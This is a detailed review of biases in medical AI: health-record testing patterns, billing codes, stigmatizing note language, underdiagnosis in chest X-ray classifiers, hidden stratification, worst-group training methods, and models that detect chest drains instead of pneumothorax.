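A patient's white blood cell count may be high, but the record will not show it unless a doctor orders the test. Doctors order tests when they suspect a problem, so the order itself is evidence about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how strong that evidence is by using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict whether each would be alive about three years later.

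For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, having had the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result and after adjustment for age, sex and race. Survival was lower among tested patients for 211 of these tests and higher for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine checkups.

The white blood cell count shows how timing can outweigh the result:

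| Normal result | Survival | Abnormal result | Survival (low count / high count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 4 a.m. | 85.4% | Tested at 4 p.m. | 93.0% / 91.4% |
| Tested on a Sunday | 87.8% | Tested on a Wednesday | 87.4% / 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% / 95.3% |

Patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. died more often than patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. The hour of a test reflects a patient's health rather than affecting it, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Similarly, a second test within a day usually means that someone is worried. Whether the patient was staying in the hospital or visiting a clinic explained only part of the pattern.

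Agniel and colleagues then compared two kinds of model for predicting survival, using the 210 tests that enough patients had taken at least twice. One kind used the test results, and the other used only the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. Both also included age, sex and race. For 174 tests, at least one kind predicted better than age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of these (68 percent) timing predicted better than the results. The results were still useful, since a model with both kinds of information was the best for 127 of the 210 tests. The models were simple and considered one type of test at a time, so the 68 percent reflects the relative strength of the two signals and doesn't show what a modern model with the full record would rely on.

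Agniel and colleagues treat the timing of tests as useful information rather than noise to remove, since a model that explicitly includes it can predict better. This is risky because the signal depends on local routine. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* points out that hospitals commonly draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds. If a hospital began to test every inpatient at 4 a.m., a model that had learned to treat that hour as a bad sign would overestimate their risk.

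The same review describes how researchers can mistake the effects of a care routine for biology. Researchers found a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients and attributed it to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

Care routines also affect which patients enter a dataset. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients in class 4 of a standard physical health scale, on which class 1 is the healthiest, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in class 1. A developer who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore keep mostly sick ones.

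Recent models have the same problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists clinicians' tendency to order tests when they suspect a problem as a source of bias in its data. Its model fills in missing laboratory values but can still partly detect which ones were missing, so the researchers separately measured how much the testing pattern contributed.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, audited an intensive care dataset for features that could become shortcuts when a model predicts death. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not evidence of the condition. Many of the features models could most easily detect were missing measurements, such as an unrecorded temperature. Others were traces of treatment, such as ventilator use, comparable to the chest drains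 visible on some X-rays. The team estimated that relying on some of these features could lower AUC by as much as 0.2 in the worst case. They based this estimate on artificial features added under controlled conditions, not on a loss observed in a hospital.

### Codes and wording shaped by billing

Many health-record models learn from diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing. A code for diabetes gives the date of diagnosis, which may be years after the disease began. Agniel and colleagues add that the code for a visit may depend more on the insurer's payment rules than on the patient's reason for coming. In one study they cite, doctors recorded many more new diagnoses related to depression when there was a financial reward for screening. A model trained on those codes would treat this as a rise in depression, although much of the increase may have come from doctors looking for it more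 often.

Cahoon and colleagues name billing incentives and legal pressures among the causes of long, repetitive notes. Template sentences satisfy billing and legal requirements whether or not a colleague learns anything new about the patient from them. This evidence is about the records, not the models. The models scored nearly the same with and without template text, which suggests that they lost little by not seeing it on the tasks tested.

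### Stigmatizing language

Some phrases convey the writer's opinion of the patient. Writing "the patient claims to brush their teeth" instead of "the patient brushes their teeth" suggests that the writer doubts the patient. Drenkow and colleagues examined a dataset of 5,201 passages from medical records, each built around a word or phrase that experts had identified as a possible sign of bias. The labels cover three themes: whether the patient is believable or stubborn, whether the patient follows medical advice, and how the patient looks and behaves. They note that earlier research found that clinicians use such language more often for some demographic groups than for others.

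Their audit measured how strongly each attribute of a passage is associated with the label, and how easily software can infer that attribute from the text. For passages about following advice and about appearance, clinical specialty was more strongly associated with the label than race or sex was. A classifier could therefore learn to judge a phrase partly by whether the note comes from surgery, for example, rather than only by how the writer used the phrase.

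An earlier analysis looked for demographic information in the internal representations of classifiers trained on the same passages. Only the patient's sex could be recovered better than a baseline, and only in the passages about believability. Race could not be recovered better than the baseline for any theme.

In practice, the classifiers can still infer race. About 95 percent of the pediatric patients in the dataset were Black, and all the obstetrics and gynecology patients were female. A model that recognizes a pediatric note can therefore usually infer the patient's race, even if someone has deleted every mention of it. The passages were also only short windows of text around a keyword, and a full note contains many more clues.

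The audit concerned models that classify stigmatizing phrases. A model that writes notes has a different problem, because imitation training rewards it for using each phrase as often as clinicians did for similar patients. If clinicians wrote "claims" more often about one group, and the input gives clues to the group, the model would learn to do the same in its notes. This prediction follows from the training method, but the audit did not test it.

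### Underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

Researchers have studied differences between patient groups more thoroughly in models trained on report labels. For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and all three combined. They focused on the label "no finding", which an X-ray received if its report affirmed none of the listed diseases. Uncertain and unmentioned diseases counted as absent, so an X-ray whose report omitted its only abnormality was labeled "no finding".

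The underdiagnosis rate was the share of patients with a disease label whom the model classified as healthy. In MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. CheXpert and the combined dataset showed the same pattern for sex and age, but neither had data on race or insurance for this analysis.

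In ChestX-ray14, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and patients over 80. Its test set had only 37 "no finding" X-rays from patients over 80, and its X-rays came from a hospital that admits patients because they have an illness under study.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups the models more often wrongly called healthy were less often wrongly called ill. They took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, because if the models were simply less accurate for those groups, both kinds of error should increase. They argued that the models probably reproduced, and perhaps amplified, doctors' known tendency to underdiagnose the same groups.

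Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that different disease rates can produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, 7 percent of white women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21 percent of Black women under 40. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used a single cut-off for everyone.

The effect follows from Bayes' rule, in which the odds after seeing an image are the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose an X-ray's appearance triples the odds that the patient is healthy, and the model can tell which group the patient belongs to:

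| Group | "No finding" rate | Odds before the image | Odds after the image | Probability of "no finding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women over 40 | 7% | 0.075 | 0.226 | 18% |
| Black women under 40 | 21% | 0.266 | 0.797 | 44% |

With a cut-off of 30 percent, the model classifies only the younger woman as healthy, although the evidence in the two images is equally strong. Across many patients, her group will have more missed disease and fewer false alarms, even if every label is correct.

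Models can often tell the groups apart. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, which learned by matching X-rays with reports. A simple classifier used CheXzero's internal representation of 480 X-rays to identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78 and women with an AUC of 0.92. Three radiologists who looked at the same X-rays identified race barely better than chance.

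However, the disease rates come from report labels. If radiologists more often overlooked or omitted disease in younger Black women, that would also raise the "no finding" rate for these women. Bernhardt and colleagues stress that the two explanations need different remedies. Developers can correct for different disease rates by reweighting the data or adjusting cut-offs. If the labels for one group are systematically wrong, relabelling the images is the most effective remedy.

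They also objected that the test labels came from the same reports as the training labels. If those labels omitted disease in one group, a model that had learned to miss it could match the test labels and show no gap, while a model that correctly detected it could appear to treat the group differently. Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) published a second critical reply, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

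Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues anticipated part of the objection in their original paper. They argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when disease rates differ, because a sick patient the model labels healthy misses out on care whatever the cause. They also reported that a "no finding" result was more reliable for women and younger patients, because fewer of them were ill. Whether the model appears fair therefore depends on whether one compares patients who are ill or patients the model labels healthy.

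### Errors in reading the reports of older patients

Labeling software could also have caused the gaps, if it misread reports on some groups more often. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) had a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the CheXpert labeler had marked "no finding". The label was right for only 64.1 percent of them. Accuracy differed significantly by age and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. It did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity.

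These errors are a poor explanation for the 2021 result, because young patients had the most accurate labels but among the highest underdiagnosis rates. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant difference in AUC between Black and white patients, although their model called sick Black patients healthy more often at a fixed cut-off. That fits the explanation based on disease rates but doesn't rule out unequal omissions, because the radiologist read only the reports and could not see what their writers had left out.

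Technical corrections did not help much. Methods that forced equal error rates across groups did so by making the model worse for every group, and no method did better for the worst-off group than balancing the training data.

*Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) confirmed the problem with age for other labeling software. Three radiologists labeled 692 reports from MIMIC-CXR and 3,665 from Indiana University, and the researchers compared the labels from four tools with theirs. On the MIMIC-CXR reports, the tools' overall accuracy ranged from 88.7 to 92.2 percent. Three tools, including the CheXpert labeler, had their highest error rates for patients over 80, averaging 15.8 percent. GPT-4 had its highest error rate, 8.3 percent, for patients aged 60 to 80. Older patients tend to have more diseases at once, which may make their reports harder to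 label.

Image labels avoid both the software's errors and the report writer's omissions. Yang and colleagues used them to test CheXzero on 666 CheXpert images, and compared its gaps between groups with those of three radiologists. The rate at which CheXzero missed an enlarged cardiomediastinum varied more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' rate did, although its AUC for that finding was 0.917. This is better evidence of a problem in the model than a test on report labels can give. But the researchers again used one cut-off for all groups, and the sample was small. About 5 percent of all CheXpert images are of Black patients, which would be about 36 of the 666, so the size of the racial gap is uncertain.

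## Hidden stratification: subgroups that average scores conceal

Researchers can compare a model's errors by age, sex or race only if someone has recorded those attributes. A model may also fail on a kind of case that nobody has labeled, such as faint fractures or X-rays that show a pacemaker. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). Their example is the label "lung cancer", which covers both solid and partly solid tumors, whether near the center of the lung or its edge. If "lung cancer" is the only label, a model can do badly on one of these subgroups without anyone noticing.

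An average score can conceal a model's failure on a small subgroup because large subgroups dominate the average. Suppose 95 percent of a disease's cases belong to one subgroup, and a model detects 98 percent of those cases but only half of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is still 95.6 percent. Serious forms of a disease are often rarer than mild ones, so the model may miss the patients at greatest risk.

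### Four possible causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four reasons why a model might do worse on a subgroup:

- The subgroup is rare, so the model has few examples to learn from.
- Its labels are less accurate than those of other subgroups.
- Its distinguishing features are subtle, and training favors cases that are easier to learn.
- It lacks a shortcut that other subgroups have, such as the chest drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

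Omissions in reports contribute to hidden stratification mainly through poor labels. If radiologists mention severe cases of a disease and leave out mild ones, the mild cases become a poorly labeled subgroup. Mild cases are usually also harder to see, so poor labels and subtle visual signs tend to occur together.

### Three ways to look for hidden subgroups

Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test data, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. Developers can then report a score for each subgroup, and a professional body could agree on a standard list. This misses any subgroup the experts didn't think of, and the list can become outdated when a new treatment changes what the images look like. Labeling every combination of disease type, severity and patient background is also impractical. Even existing labels may go unused, as in one well-known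 skin cancer study that had labels for more than 2,000 diagnoses but reported results only for broad categories.

In error auditing, an expert reviews the model's mistakes and looks for patterns. The expert doesn't need to guess the subgroups beforehand and labels only those that look worrying. But patterns are hard to notice when a dangerous subgroup contributes only a few errors. The audit also relies on labels taken from the reports, so if both the report and the model miss an enlarged heart, the case counts as correct and the expert never sees it.

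The third approach clusters images by the model's internal features, the numbers a network computes from an image just before its final answer. A cluster with many errors may correspond to a hidden subgroup. This takes less of the experts' time, but it works only if the subgroup is reasonably separate from other cases in those features. Someone also has to work out what the images in the cluster have in common.

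### Experiments with labeled subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested two of the proposed causes on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 everyday images in 20 broad classes, each with five equally common subgroups. They trained a network on the broad classes only and measured its accuracy on each subgroup. Accuracy on the worst subgroup could be more than 30 percentage points lower than on its parent class. When they shuffled the subgroup labels within each class, the variance between subgroups fell by an average of 66 percent, so chance alone cannot explain the differences.

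They then damaged the training data for one subgroup at a time, either by removing 75 percent of its images or by replacing 25 percent of its labels with a random wrong class. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Images tested | Original data | 75% of the subgroup removed | 25% of its labels randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Parent class of dolphins | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
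| Mountains | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Parent class of mountains | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The parent classes lost at most 5 points. Each parent class's score is an average over five subgroups, so a 17-point loss on mountains lowers it by only 3.4 points. The rest of the 5-point drop must come from small losses on the other four subgroups. Wrong labels did much more damage to mountains than to dolphins. The experiment tested only these two subgroups, so it can't show how large the effect usually is.

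The second experiment used a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1 percent of 643 fractures. A radiologist labeled the fractures by location and appearance:

| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 0.911 |
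| Subtrochanteric (lower down the thigh bone) | 29 | 0.957 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |

By these figures, the model missed about 12 fractures, and about four of them were subtle, although subtle fractures were only 6 percent of the total. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because subtrochanteric fractures were even rarer and the model found a larger share of them. The AUC for subtle and cervical fractures did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so comparing AUCs would not have revealed the problem. Only sensitivity at the cut-off the model used differed significantly.

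In the third experiment, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on MURA, a dataset of bone and joint X-rays that radiologists had labeled "normal" or "abnormal" during their ordinary work. One radiologist had later reviewed the labels by type of abnormality. The table gives the model's sensitivity at a cut-off where it correctly labels half of the normal X-rays as normal.

| Abnormality | Share of cases | Cases that the original labels caught | Model's sensitivity |
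|---|---|---|---|
| Metalwork, such as plates and screws | 11% | 85% | 1.00 |
| Fracture | 30% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 60% | 0.80 |

The model's AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metalwork and only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which had the least accurate labels.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also checked whether clustering could find the subgroups. They divided the test cases of each class into two to five clusters and compared clusters with high and low error rates. On CIFAR-100, bears made up 36 percent of a high-error cluster and 6 percent of a low-error one. Forests and lamps were also concentrated in high-error clusters. On MURA, clustering didn't separate metalwork, the abnormality the model detected best, from degenerative joint disease, the one it detected worst. Metalwork made up 29 percent of the high-error cluster and 26 percent of the low-error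 one, and degenerative joint disease made up 12 and 8 percent.

### Whether omissions explain the weak subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues hypothesize that radiologists often leave out unimportant findings, which makes the labels for those findings less accurate. The MURA dataset seems to fit this hypothesis, because degenerative joint disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. But the researchers didn't correct the labels and retrain the model, so they couldn't separate the effect of poor labels from that of subtle features.

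Label quality doesn't fully explain the model's performance. The model detected metalwork better than fractures, even though metalwork was rarer and its labels were less accurate. This is probably because metal is bright and sharply outlined on an X-ray.

The CIFAR-100 experiment isolates the effect of wrong labels, but its errors were random, and random errors differ from omissions. When 25 percent of the mountain images receive a random wrong class, each of the 19 other classes gets only about 1.3 percent of them. The remaining 75 percent keep the right class, so a network with unlimited data could still learn the correct answer. The loss of accuracy came from having limited data.

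Omissions only change labels from present to absent. If radiologists mention a recognizable subgroup less than half the time, its most common label will be "absent", and more data can't correct this.

The MURA labels identified 60 percent of degenerative joint disease, so a model that learned them perfectly would give an obvious case a score of about 0.6. A clearly normal joint would score well below that, so the AUC would stay high. The actual AUC of 0.76 suggests that subtle features also mattered, or that the radiologists had mostly labeled nearly normal-looking joints as normal.

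A direct test would remove labels from one subgroup, leave the images unchanged and measure how much performance drops. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) came close in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*. They trained models to detect abnormal chest X-rays after changing 30 percent of the positive labels on frontal views to negative. But they were testing methods for finding weak subgroups, so they kept only the models whose accuracy differed by at least 10 points between the affected group and the rest. Because of this selection, their results don't show how often such omissions create a weak subgroup.

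The simulation by Kobayashi and colleagues removed mentions of a finding at random, without targeting any one subgroup. Neither that simulation nor MURA measures how much of a model's poor performance on a subgroup comes from omissions.

### Training for the worst group

GEORGE is a method that tries to find weak subgroups and improve them without subgroup labels. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, describe two stages:

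1. They train an ordinary classifier on the broad classes, then cluster its internal features separately within each class. Software chooses the number of clusters and looks for small ones that standard clustering tends to miss.
2. They train a new classifier that treats each cluster as a subgroup and tries to do well on the worst of them.

Ordinary training minimizes the average penalty over all cases. The second stage instead minimizes

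$$\max_c \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where cluster $c$ has $n_c$ cases and $\ell$ is the penalty for the classifier's answer $f(x_i)$ when the label is $y_i$. A cluster of 50 cases can then matter as much as a cluster of 5,000. This helps when a model neglects a subgroup because it is rare. It can't help when the subgroup looks so much like another class that no model could tell them apart.

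The table shows results for the worst subgroup in each dataset. The last column is for a classifier trained with the true subgroup labels.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | GEORGE | True subgroup labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds, some on unusual backgrounds | Accuracy | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Low or high digits, with few 8s | Accuracy | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Blond or not blond, with few blond men | Accuracy | 41.1% | 52.4% | 85.9% |
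| Benign or malignant skin lesions, including some that needed a biopsy | AUC | 0.872 | 0.881 | 0.876 |

GEORGE improved performance on the worst subgroup in the first three tasks and lowered overall accuracy by less than two points. The gain on skin lesions, the only medical task, was within the variation between runs.

Poor clustering explains some of the remaining gap. One cluster contained 90 percent of the blond men in the training data, but they made up only 13 percent of that cluster, so most of the extra emphasis in the second stage of training went to images of other people. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a network pretrained on a large image collection, accuracy for blond men rose to 86.0 percent, as good as with the true labels. The same change made the results on birds worse.

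The first stage may be more useful in medicine than the second. In 60 percent of runs, it split the benign skin lesions photographed without a colored patch into two groups. In one, 77 percent of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7 percent in the other. The classifier's AUC was 0.956 overall but 0.872 for lesions that needed a biopsy, so a cut-off chosen from the overall results would miss more cancers among those lesions than intended.

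The clusters can still understate a problem. The ordinary hair-color classifier was 95.7 percent accurate overall and 59.1 percent on the worst cluster, but 41.1 percent on the worst true subgroup.

GEORGE also assumes that the broad labels are correct, a serious limitation when labels come from reports. Suppose radiologists in intensive care leave most enlarged hearts out of their reports. These X-rays would be labeled "absent", and GEORGE would keep them with the other "absent" cases because it clusters each labeled class separately. If the classifier correctly recognized the enlarged hearts, their cluster would have a very high penalty. The second stage would then give that cluster the most weight and train the new classifier to call those hearts normal. Sohoni and colleagues did not test this.

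### Finding subgroups without metadata

Several newer methods look for subgroups on which a model performs poorly. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) clusters images using features from CLIP, a general vision-language model, and the predictions of the medical model under review. The clustering needs no diagnosis labels or metadata (recorded details such as age, sex or camera view).

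The first test of the method used chest X-rays with two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, which appeared more often on images with the disease. Without any information about the marks, the method found groups of images that matched them and exposed the resulting differences in accuracy. On real skin images, it found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the classifier was 5 percent accurate.

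*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a model that detects enlarged hearts. The researchers divided 22,281 test X-rays from Stanford into 15 groups, then looked for metadata that distinguished each one. The table shows six of the groups.

| Group | What distinguished it | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
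|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | – | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| A5 | High scores from the model | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A10 | Pacemakers, high scores, X-rays taken from behind | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| A4 | Tubes, lines or other devices, and something unknown | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| A14 | Tubes, lines or other devices, and something unknown | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
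| A6 | Unknown | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 |

Accuracy was misleading in group A0, where the model was right about 89 percent of the men but found only a tenth of those labeled with an enlarged heart. Across all 15 groups, sensitivity, the share of labeled cases the model found, ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. When the researchers instead grouped patients by metadata such as age, sex and race, it ranged only from 0.39 to 0.60.

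The method itself produces part of this wider range, because the model's own predictions help to form the groups. A group of images with high scores will have high sensitivity and low specificity almost by definition. In A5 the model called nearly every heart enlarged, so its accuracy of 0.61 is the share of images labelled as enlarged. Only A5 differed significantly from the rest in AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, but grouping images with similar scores can by itself lower AUC. The artificial marks are better evidence that the method can find real subgroups, although most medical differences are less obvious than these marks.

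Because the labels come from reports, some of the apparent false alarms in A5 could be real findings that the reports omitted. A large gap in measured performance is a reason to look more closely at a group, but someone has to check the images to tell whether the model or the labels are wrong.

Metadata can't always explain the groups. A4 and A14 had similar profiles, but their sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that an expert should examine such images, and that hospitals could meanwhile send similar patients to a specialist instead of relying on the model. They also used A10 to retrain the model for the worst group. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0 to 73.2 percent, but the gain is uncertain because only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations.

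The groups also depend on the features. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text, they found groups linked to lung diseases and a group of older patients, but no longer found one linked to body mass index. They suggest that the reports used to train BiomedCLIP may have mentioned age more often than weight. If so, clinicians' writing habits also affect the tools used to find hidden subgroups.

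In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) look for hidden failures by clustering X-rays by the balance between coarse shapes and fine detail in the image. They argue against using the model's internal features for this. Training teaches a network to ignore variations that seem irrelevant to its task, so its features may suppress the irregularities that cause it to fail.

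The AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same size and disease rate, sometimes nearly twice as much. It was often much lower on very unusual images, but in a Spanish dataset, the AUC on such images was higher than average for two of the three findings.

Sohoni and colleagues argue the opposite. A classifier's answer depends only on its features, so if two subgroups of a class had identical features, it would do equally well on both. If its accuracy differs between them, the features must differ too. Both arguments can be right, because the difference in features may be too slight for clustering to detect and may not reveal the cause. Sohoni's argument also requires correct labels. If radiologists on one ward mention enlarged hearts less often, measured accuracy can differ between wards even when the features don't.

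Liu, Bhatia and Fetit deliberately created three kinds of failure in chest X-ray models, then tested how well clustering found them using seven combinations of images, report text and metadata. The table shows the affected subgroup's share of the ten leading cases in the best cluster. The baseline is the subgroup's share of all misclassified cases.

| Cause of the failure | Baseline | Images only | Best combination |
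|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.472 | 0.567 | 0.638 (images and metadata) |
| Rare subgroup | 0.301 | 0.621 | 0.909 (metadata only) |
| Positive labels changed to negative | 0.672 | 0.667 | 0.744 (reports and metadata) |

The failure most like omission was the hardest to find. Only three of the seven combinations beat the baseline, and images alone did not. With metadata alone, more than half of the runs produced no usable cluster. Results improved when the affected subgroup made up 30 percent of the test set instead of 20 percent, so the small test sets of 300 images were part of the problem. The high score for rare subgroups is also less impressive than it looks, because the metadata recorded the camera view that defined the subgroup.

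Some tools use a separate language-based model to describe what the members of a cluster have in common. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) warns that these descriptions may mislead because they have no direct connection to how the reviewed model reached its answers. They may also reflect the biases of the model that wrote them.

CB-SLICE works with classifiers that first predict understandable concepts, such as whether a skin lesion is asymmetrical, and then use only those concepts to make a diagnosis. It changes one concept at a time to see which ones affect the diagnosis most, then groups errors that involve the same concepts. The explanation is therefore based on how the classifier calculates its diagnosis. However, the classifier needs concept labels for training, and labels taken from reports would lack whatever the radiologists left out.

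*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPRA, which estimates missing metadata from the images themselves. Developers choose the attributes, such as age, sex and camera view, and use a small set of images with recorded metadata to calibrate the estimates. They can then check the model's errors by estimated attribute or pass the estimates to a training method that focuses on the worst-performing group.

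Li and colleagues combined CAPRA with five training methods and tested them on photographs of retinas and skin lesions and on chest X-rays. Accuracy for the worst group improved in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was the strongest method for chest X-rays, which retrains only the last layer of the network. CAPRA lowered its accuracy for the worst group from 77.7 to 74.5 percent and its balanced accuracy from 89.5 to 81.0 percent. Because developers choose the attributes, CAPRA can't reveal a subgroup defined by something they didn't consider, which is also the main weakness of labeling subgroups in advance.

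### When wrong labels mislead the remedies

Many methods look for neglected subgroups by finding cases with a high training loss. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a model, then trains a second one with more weight on the cases the first got wrong. Mislabeled cases also have a high loss, so such methods select them too, as Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*.

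Just Train Twice could make the problem worse when reports omit findings. If a model correctly detects an enlarged heart that the report left out, the method would treat the X-ray as a difficult normal case and give it extra weight, which pushes the model harder toward the wrong answer.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARLA, a method that limits how far such cases can change a model. MARLA gives more weight to cases where the model assigned a low probability to the labeled answer. It then identifies the main directions in which the features of these cases vary and adjusts the model's output only along those directions. The table compares several methods on CheXpert when developers have no information about subgroups.

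| Method | Accuracy for the worst group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.7% | 88.6% |
| LISA, which mixes pairs of training examples | 37.4% | 81.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Retraining the classifier with balanced classes | 74.6% | 79.3% |
| MARLA | 75.3% | 79.6% |

MARLA raised accuracy for the worst group by 33.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 9 points. But retraining with balanced classes, which does not search for subgroups, did almost as well, so most of the gain on this dataset probably comes from correcting class imbalance.

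Other remedies can do harm. On records of patients with acute heart disease, the score for the worst group was 93.3 percent with ordinary training and 67.2 percent with Just Train Twice. Gourabathina and colleagues also prove that protecting only the known groups can increase errors in a group that developers left out. They list noisy labels among MARLA's limitations because it uses the labels to identify the model's errors.

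Jo and colleagues avoid the training penalty. Their method, POTER, compares the training data with a small reference set in which the labels are correct, the subgroups are known, and rare subgroups have extra weight. It gives each training case a number $f$, which is low if the case resembles the reference cases with the same label. The case's weight in training is proportional to $e^{-f/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ.

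An image of an enlarged heart labeled "absent" would be compared with images of normal hearts in the reference set, and it should receive little weight if the features distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones. That would reduce the harm from the omission, but it wouldn't teach the model that the heart is enlarged. Jo and colleagues report that POTER outperformed earlier methods even when the wrong labels were concentrated in rare subgroups, though they did not test it on omissions from medical reports.

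*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a carefully labeled set with known subgroups. Its method gave almost all the mislabeled cases from rare subgroups weights close to zero. Accuracy for the worst-performing group fell only slightly when up to 40 percent of the other held-out labels were wrong.

Methods that train without subgroup labels often still need them in the validation data to choose the final model. *ProME* (2026) uses them this way, as does *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) for every method it compares, including those designed to work without such labels. For medical images, radiologists would need to label these smaller validation sets from the images rather than the reports.

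## Models that detect the treatment instead of the disease

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. A pneumothorax image that shows a drain therefore usually comes from a patient who had already been diagnosed. A model that detects the drain can score well on such images and still miss the pneumothorax in patients who haven't been treated yet.

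### The chest drain case

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined an existing network that reproduced a well-known result on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its false alarms and missed cases and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labeled drains throughout the test set so that the team could score the network separately on pneumothoraces with and without one. The sensitivities below are for a cut-off that correctly clears half of the images without a pneumothorax.

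| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.94 | – |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

At that cut-off, the network missed 1 percent of the treated cases and 15 percent of the untreated ones. According to the paper, 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected how the network did on treated patients.

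A hospital would want the model to find the untreated patients. According to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*, some forms of pneumothorax end in cardiovascular collapse and respiratory failure if untreated. Patients who already have a drain are at almost no risk from the pneumothorax, and their doctors know about it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve a model that detects the drain instead of the pneumothorax based on its overall score, because the test images reflect the usual mix of patients.

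The team also found the pattern by clustering the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features, which required no drain labels. Drains appeared in 84 percent of the low-error cluster and 17 percent of the high-error one. Researchers have since used the case to test newer methods of finding subgroups on which a model performs poorly, such as *LADDER* (2024).

### How far label errors could explain the gap

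The published overall AUC of 0.87 and the 80 percent share of cases with drains may be inconsistent. If the team compared cases with and without drains against the same images without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by the number of cases. With drains in 80 percent of cases, that average is 0.91. A share of about 60 percent would fit the published AUC better. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) list drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the same test set, or 63 percent, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*.

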